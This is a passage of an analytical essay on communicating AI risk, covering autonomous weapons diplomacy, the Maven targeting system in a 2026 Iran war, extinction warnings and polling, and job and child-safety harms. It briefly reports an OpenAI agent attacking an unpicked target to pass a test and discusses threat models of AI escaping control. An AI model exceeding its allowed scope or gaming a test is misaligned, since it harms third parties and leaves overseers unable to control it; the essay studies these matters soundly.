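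Mentioning rivals also changes opinion. In an older survey, Brookings researchers found that 30% of adult internet users in the United States wanted AI developed for warfare and 39% did not. When the question added that adversaries were already developing such weapons, support rose to 45% and opposition fell to 25%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a later Gallup poll, where opponents led by 48% to 39% until the question mentioned another country. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz told a student audience that once adversaries have the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away". Countries have sometimes given up a weapon before their rivals did, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969, but campaigners can't count on an audience to think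 of that unprompted.

### The treaty

A communicator who opens with military robots can at least point out that governments are already discussing a remedy. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up further consultations in New York. Such resolutions aren't binding, but they show what most countries support.

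The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a majority isn't enough to pass a proposal. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, opponents including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the delegates instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

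The Swiss chairman called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and campaigners complained that the mandate had been diluted. All of them have a point. States now have to write a text rather than just hold another round of discussion, but the countries that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

Campaigners should also be careful with their strongest statistic. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* makes the claim in its title, but JURIST describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, and being open to negotiation is a weaker commitment than support.

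Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer had warned that the campaign was copying the wrong models. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they compare it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, which the CCW banned in 1995, and against landmines, which a separate treaty banned in 1997 after the CCW had failed to. Campaigners can hold up a landmine, and in the 1990s thousands of people had lost legs to one. Autonomy is harder to show because it is a function that engineers can add to many different weapons, often by changing the software, and an autonomous drone can look just like a piloted one.

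Rosert and Sauer therefore advise campaigners to change their forum, their arguments and the kind of rule they ask for. They would put less weight on indiscriminate killing, which better technology might reduce, and more on human dignity. They would also require human control over the use of force rather than ban a category of weapon. The advice about indiscriminate killing looks sound, given how quickly Americans came to accept the more accurate drone. It is less clear whether appeals to dignity can sustain a mass campaign, since dignity has so far been a weak predictor of what people choose.

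The landmine campaign also suggests that willing countries could get around the consensus rule by signing a treaty among themselves. Such a treaty might create a norm, but the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably not join.

### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave the military framing its most prominent real case. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, but it does make careful checking seem less likely.

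One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

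It matters which explanation is right, because each one calls for a different remedy.

| If the main cause was | Then the remedy is | Would a ban on autonomous weapons have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Check and update the target lists | No |
| Ignored warnings | Discipline, and time to act on warnings | No |
| Too much trust in the software | Slower approval by people who can question it | Only if it also set standards for human control |

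None of these causes makes Maven an autonomous weapon, because it helped people find and choose targets, and people ordered the strikes. The causes can also combine. Failing to update a database is an ordinary human error, but a system that turns the database into hundreds of targets a day leaves people less time to notice that a building is now a school. Research reviewed by Jungherr and colleagues finds that people who supervise automated systems can lose track of the situation and become worse at stepping in.

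A communicator who says that AI killed the children of Minab is therefore going beyond the evidence. They can fairly say that the American military used AI to choose targets faster than ever before, that a strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school, and that the public still doesn't know what part the software played. This version is less dramatic, but it should still be accurate after the Pentagon publishes its findings.

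Minab is also a poor example of what people object to most. In January 2026, a month before the war, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These included analysing satellite images, identifying targets for air strikes, and a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated the defence system least appropriate. They were more accepting of AI that picks targets for a human to approve, which is closer to what Maven does. The war may have changed that, but anyone using Minab as an example would have to persuade people that human approval can be a formality, which takes longer to explain than a killer robot.

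Around the same time, the AI company Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon did not accept that a supplier could set such conditions. Maven reportedly ran Claude during the war. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

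Fully autonomous killing was the use that people in the nine-country survey liked least, which suggests that Anthropic drew its line in a popular place. But a person could dislike autonomous weapons and still think that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide what its army does with the software it buys. Respondents were asked how appropriate each military use of AI was, but not who should set the limits, so their answers can't show which side of the dispute the public took.

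The dispute is useful for explaining AI risk because it shows how little separates a general-purpose chatbot from a targeting system. It also shows a weakness of company rules. If the head of the firm doesn't know whether its model helped choose a target, he can't know whether the customer is following those rules.

### From weapons to losing control

Military robots make a good opening because they are easy to picture, the harm needs no explanation, and diplomats will be working on a text for the next two years. They also illustrate the danger that more Americans put first, which is people using AI to do harm.

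The problem with this story is that nearly all its machines are obedient. The Harpy attacks the kind of radar it was built to attack, and the drones in *Slaughterbots* kill the people on their list. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the drones are dangerous only when the wrong people own them. The extinction framing depends on systems that resist their makers' control, and *Slaughterbots* doesn't explain why a system would do that. *The Terminator* does show machines turning on people, but viewers may wrongly conclude from it that the danger is hatred or consciousness.

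Some people nevertheless argue that the two dangers are connected. In a podcast, the Future of Life Institute asked Scharre whether regulating autonomous weapons matters for the long-term problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Regulation might matter in at least three ways.

One is escalation. If two armies field weapons that react faster than officers can think, a false alarm could start a battle before anyone has decided to fight. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. The highly automated Patriot air defence system has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, with deadly results. An audience learns from this that machines can do things nobody wanted. But a Patriot battery that misreads a radar signal is malfunctioning, not working around its operators, and better engineering may fix it.

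Arms racing is another connection between military robots and other AI, and it is a real one because fear of a rival works against caution in both. It gives a general a reason to field a drone before testing it properly, and an AI company the same reason to release a model early. Unfortunately, it is also the part most likely to backfire with the public, because mentioning a rival makes people more eager to build the weapons.

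A finding from Jungherr and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They measured how dangerous people thought AI was with four questions, including whether it could take control over people's lives and whether it could threaten humanity's existence. They expected people who were more worried to be less supportive of military AI, but found them slightly more supportive, even of the fully autonomous defence system. Perhaps worried people want such a powerful technology on their own side, or perhaps people who take AI seriously give higher answers to every question about it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an audience that has learned to fear AI will not necessarily oppose its own army having it.

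The last connection is that an AI system that escapes control can do more damage if somebody has already given it weapons and the authority to use them. This is the strongest of the three arguments because it explains why a rule about human control would be worth having even if the audience later turns out to be right about the larger danger. But it only works on people who already believe that a system could escape control, and everyone else will take it as another reason to buy reliable drones.

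The missing step has to come from another example, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agent attacked a target that no human had picked, in order to pass a test. A speaker could open with the Harpy, which does what its makers built it to do, then describe the agent, which did not, and ask what happens when an army puts software like the agent into a weapon like the Harpy. This takes perhaps a minute longer than stopping at the Harpy. None of the experiments on autonomous weapons described here tested whether hearing about these weapons helps people explain how AI could escape control, so it is still unclear whether an audience would follow the longer argument.

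## Opening with extinction

The extinction framing begins with an AI system that its own makers can't control, which the military robot framing leaves out. The problem is that such a system could kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity. The cause is that companies are trying to build superintelligence before anybody knows how to make it safe. Nobody could undo the harm afterwards, so people who use this framing ask for a pause, a ban or an international agreement rather than compensation or a product recall.

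That is the full version. Many extinction warnings contain only part of it, and they often leave out the remedy.

### From one sentence to a bill

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Hundreds of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

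The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. He was right, but the statement doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone or what anyone should do about it, so people who wanted to outlaw superintelligence could sign it alongside people who were trying to build it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters also agreed with the statement.

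In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can't choose exactly what goals an AI system ends up with, because they train modern systems rather than design them piece by piece. A superintelligence with the wrong goals, they argue, would have no reason to keep people alive. "Anyone" in the title includes careful companies, and the two expect these to fail just as careless ones would. If they are right, better safety rules won't help, and neither will a law in only one country, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt.

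In 2025, Hinton, Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people signed a call for governments to ban superintelligence, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They want the ban to last until scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public consents.

The warning that reached the most people came from inside the industry. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said that the company does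 "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His estimate is one expert's judgement, which no one has a way to check.

Coxon's post blamed the danger on racing by both companies, but it offered the general public almost no remedy. Emily Forlini, a technology reporter, heard about the post from a friend on the arts beat who wanted to know what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon gave her nothing to tell the friend. He named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and he appealed mainly to other AI researchers.

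Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, so the post can't have prompted it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

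| Text | Danger | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement (2023) | Extinction | AI, with no further detail | Make it "a global priority" |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Everyone dies | Anyone who builds superintelligence with today's methods | A worldwide halt |
| Coxon's post (2026) | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing | Researchers should call for different conditions |
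| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | People lose control of AI and, with it, power | Companies build systems they can't control | A ban, a pause and international agreements |

A detailed remedy gives opponents something to attack. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. This is much less demanding than the usual definition, AI that far exceeds people. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate AI research. Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can already do this, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies are using now. People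 who tell pollsters they want to ban superintelligence probably don't expect the ban to cover AI already in use.

The word "superintelligence" may also become harder to use. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that AI in general would be renamed "super intelligence". Cappelletti also wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it.

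### What people think after hearing the argument

Two studies asked people how likely they thought extinction was, showed them the case for worrying about it, and then asked them again.

The earlier study dates from 2023. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read a news article or watched a video about the danger. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The videos raised the estimates more than the articles did.

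Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to wipe out humanity. After the article or video, between 26% and 64% of each group (40% on average) moved AI up their list or added it. This second result is weaker than it looks because the study counted people who moved AI down as "no effect" instead of subtracting them. If everyone had answered a bit carelessly both times, some would have moved AI up by chance, and the study would have recorded them as successes. The average estimate doesn't have this problem, because falls cancel out rises.

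The articles and videos did not increase support for military involvement in AI development, despite the worry that frightened people will want their own army to have the technology.

The second study took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

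Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that increase is partly a product of the answer options. People chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, whose midpoints are 50% and 70%, so a few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
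|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if the argument itself persuaded people, since the others had mostly heard it already. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. Two lowered it, perhaps because Kestin's counterarguments meant more to them, but two people are too few to tell.

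Neither study had a control group. Suppose Kestin and Soares had randomly sent half the audience to a lecture about black holes and given both halves the same surveys. If the black-hole group's estimates had also risen, something other than the argument would have caused that rise, such as having an hour to reconsider a hasty first answer. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the change came from the argument.

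The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. They started at 50%, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question. People who would never go to such a talk might react differently. Georgiadis avoided some of this problem by recruiting through a paid survey website, but people on such websites tend to be more educated and more liberal than the public.

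Audience members also face pressure to give the expected answer. After an hour of hearing that AI will kill everyone, they can easily guess which way the organisers hope their views will move. Anonymous surveys reduce this pressure, but some people will still want to be polite. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study.

Both studies are decent evidence that the argument doesn't put off people who are willing to listen to it. But they measured opinions straight away, so they don't show that anyone still believed it a month later or acted on it.

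### Three proposed psychological barriers

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think most people will not listen to a campaign that opens with extinction. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that campaigners should not lead with it, partly because it came last in their own test of messages. They propose three psychological barriers, each based on older research about other subjects.

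The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding more tightly to their existing values. In a 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked municipal judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

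Applying that finding to AI is a big step, because the judges were punishing somebody, not deciding whether to listen to a warning. A person who holds more tightly to their values after a reminder of death might even become keener to protect humanity. The evidence for the theory is also weaker than it used to be. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories, with about 2,200 participants in total, had failed to reproduce one of its classic results.

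The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed this in 1975 when they asked people to extend series of numbers that rose faster and faster, and the guesses were far too low. For example, something that doubles every six months will be 1,024 times its original size after five years, or ten doublings. A person who expects it to keep growing by the amount it gained in the first six months will predict that it will be only 11 times its original size.

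Somebody who thinks about AI in this way may expect superintelligence, and therefore the danger, much later than a person who expects repeated doublings, but can still believe in the danger. Expecting it later is only a mistake if AI keeps improving exponentially. Most Americans have already told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, so a failure to notice its speed can't be much of an obstacle now.

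The third barrier is that extinction has no link to people's own lives. In 1977 T. B. Rogers and colleagues asked people questions about a series of adjectives, such as whether a word was in large type or whether it described them. People later remembered best the words they had compared with themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that warnings also need a personal connection. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but a parent can imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot.

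This is the most plausible of the three, but remembering adjectives is very different from supporting a law, and none of the original experiments was about AI or extinction. The message test can't supply the missing evidence either, because a low score doesn't show which barrier, if any, caused it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, which fits the idea that people need a personal connection. But the film is full of death, so it should have failed if thoughts of death make people turn away.

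### Fear and something to do about it

Health researchers have spent decades studying whether frightening people gets them to act. In 1992 Kim Witte proposed a model in which people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. If it frightens them, they then consider whether the suggested response would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to deal with the danger if they believe both, but otherwise they try to deal with their fear, for example by deciding that the threat is exaggerated.

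A 1965 experiment at Yale shows how much the second question matters. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students leaflets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a campus map showing the health centre, and advice on fitting a visit into their week. About 28% of the students with the map and advice got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those without. The more frightening leaflets made no clear difference to how many students went.

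In 2015, however, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers with about 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages had, on average, a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could take effective action. They found no circumstances in which such messages backfired, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that most people will actively dismiss a warning about extinction.

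However, most of this research is about health, where people can protect themselves. A student can choose to get a tetanus shot, but banning superintelligence would take a law or treaty. A communicator has to persuade the audience that the law or treaty would work and that one person's phone call makes some difference to whether it passes. The tetanus study doesn't show whether fear still helps under those conditions.

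### How bad people think extinction would be

Many people who work on existential risk think extinction is uniquely bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone, because only extinction prevents all the generations that could have followed.

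Most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad unless someone prompts them. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its extinction. But when they compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%, only about a quarter thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. The share rose to about three quarters when the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future.

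The researchers think that people focus on the immediate deaths, and the deaths of 80% of the world's population are already about as bad as most of us can imagine. So a speaker who cares about future generations has to mention them, because the word "extinction" alone won't make listeners think of them. A speaker who only wants people to take the danger seriously might do nearly as well by warning that AI could kill billions. That claim is also easier to defend, because the speaker doesn't have to explain how AI would kill the last survivors.

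### Did extinction warnings move the public?

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had not mobilised people. Concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls, and few people searched online for "AI extinction".

The polls from that period mostly support them. In April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults in November, 43% were. The one-sentence statement came out between the two polls and made headlines around the world, but concern was no higher afterwards. Concern seems to have fallen further by the end of 2024, when a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* put it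 at 36%.

Concern about AI ending humanity has since risen among liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the figure went from 45% to 44%.

So it is no longer true that concern about extinction doesn't move. It is much less clear what moved it.

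Warnings are one possible explanation for the rise in concern among liberals. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, but a comparison between 2023 and 2026 can't isolate the effect of one week in September. It is also hard to see why the warnings alone would have raised concern among liberals but not among conservatives, who could read the same posts.

Events may also explain Coxon's reach. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Coxon wasn't saying anything new. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and got about a million. The difference in reach must have come mostly from something other than the argument. By September the public had heard about the Hugging Face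 break-in and had turned against data centres.

Lichtenberg also mentions a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others find it more plausible too. This can happen with true claims as well as false ones, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right, and they don't show how many viewers agreed with him.

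Party politics is the explanation that best fits the split. Trump has resisted tighter regulation of AI, and the best-known bill against superintelligence comes from two of the most left-wing members of Congress. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". That language probably appeals more to people who already dislike billionaires. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

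But politicians have not divided as neatly as voters. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's post, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended the same conference on AI as Sanders. The gap among voters may also partly reflect views of technology in general. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end humanity.

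I don't think this evidence is enough to name a single cause, since events may have worried both liberals and conservatives while party loyalty reduced conservatives' worry. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same people before and after a major warning. The YouGov figures compare different groups of people, and some of those who call themselves liberal today may not have done so in 2023.

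### Whether anyone acted

Trippenbach and colleagues were mainly interested in action, and their claim about it has held up better. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, and several employees have since endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

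There is little evidence about everyone else. After Coxon's post, people on social media told each other to call their legislators, but nobody seems to have published figures for calls, donations or new members of campaign groups. AI's low salience in Gallup's September poll suggests there was no large increase in activity, although a small minority can make a lot of phone calls without affecting a national survey.

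Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026 (cited in Lichtenberg). The danger was far smaller than extinction, but the opponents had a particular building to object to and a realistic chance of stopping it.

### Telling lawmakers plainly

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, tells politicians that AI could cause human extinction. It does this "without mincing words", according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

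By its own count, ControlAI briefed more than 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026. More than 110 British lawmakers joined its campaign, and its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the group with eight other British campaigns and concludes that giving ControlAI more money is probably among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously.

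The group also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the British parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law, because parliament has little time to consider them.

These results show that politicians will publicly associate themselves with a warning about extinction. But the British campaign statement they signed, described in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. It then says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker can support all of that without wanting a ban. The 110 signatories therefore want AI regulated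 and accept superintelligence as a security threat, but some of them may hold no stronger view.

There is also no control group. The politicians who agreed to a meeting may have been the ones who were already worried. The comparison with other campaigns only partly addresses this problem, since AI was in the news far more than most of those campaigns' causes.

Still, Witte's model offers a reason why a blunt warning might work better on a lawmaker than on a member of the public. Lawmakers can question the person giving the warning and respond within days by signing a statement or proposing an amendment. To give the public a similar way to respond, a campaign would need to add a specific request to the warning, for example by naming a bill and giving the local representative's phone number and the date of the vote.

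## Opening with everyday harms

People who open with everyday harms blame careless companies and weak rules for harm that is already happening or close at hand. They usually have something specific to ask for. A voter can reject a building project, and a parent can sue a company or demand an age limit. The remedies, such as liability, audits, age limits, protection for workers and local planning rules, are familiar from other industries, and people can support them without believing a forecast about superintelligence.

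Jobs, children and data centres dominate this debate. They need separate treatment because the facts are firmer for some than for others, and the evidence that people act on these concerns also varies in strength.

### Jobs

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to demand AI regulation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), concludes that people expect AI to make their lives worse in very personal ways. In the survey, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and concern was higher among people on lower incomes. Among students, 60% worried that they would struggle to find work. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

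People's worries about work go beyond pay. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, people in its focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable, at a time when American unemployment was only 4.2%. But they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a problem for campaigners, because someone who responds to a warning about AI by retraining doesn't put any pressure on legislators. A message about jobs therefore has to explain why retraining won't be enough and what a law could do.

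It also rests on a claim that economists haven't settled. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence, using American payroll records. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed occupations.

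The 19% figure is the gap between two groups of young workers. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If each group had started with 100 workers, the first would now have 89 and the second 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. This doesn't mean that 19% of young people have lost their jobs to AI. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

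It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe their results as suggestive and say they can't yet tell whether AI caused the gap.

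Evidence from other countries is mixed too. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Canada's national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, was at least partly responsible.

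These findings are compatible, since AI could be making it harder for young people to get certain jobs while a weak economy makes it harder for them to get any job. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the research as still in its "first inning", and communicators should be similarly cautious. They can accurately say that young Americans are falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI and that AI is a plausible cause. If they say that mass unemployment has arrived, the next employment report will probably contradict them.

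### Children and chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times.

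The lawsuits made the two deaths a political issue within weeks. In September 2025 Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. The following month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or partner to the user. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided who was to blame for Sewell's death.

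Newsom signed more laws in September 2026. They include limits on chatbot sessions and penalties for technology companies that harm children, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam's mother, Maria Raine, between two legislators at an event for the laws, holding his photograph. New York followed in October, according to Holt (2026) in *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*.

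States have acted partly because Congress has not, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) explains. Eight state attorneys general, all from states that voted for Trump in 2024, also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which settled in August. Officials bringing a child safety case against an AI company can therefore build on arguments they have already used against social media.

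More families have sued, and by December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, had talked to ChatGPT at length about human flourishing. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), Habib says these conversations led Mathias to believe that a person with his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the case, opened its press release with a parent's complaint that "OpenAI is allowed to talk to children", which names the company, the victims and a permission that a law could take away.

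#### Why these stories persuade

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the strong public reaction to Adam's death with two ideas from psychology. The first is the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by asking 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because it is easier to think of words that start with a given letter. Similarly, a person who has seen Maria Raine holding her son's photograph can immediately recall a chatbot death, and may think such deaths are common.

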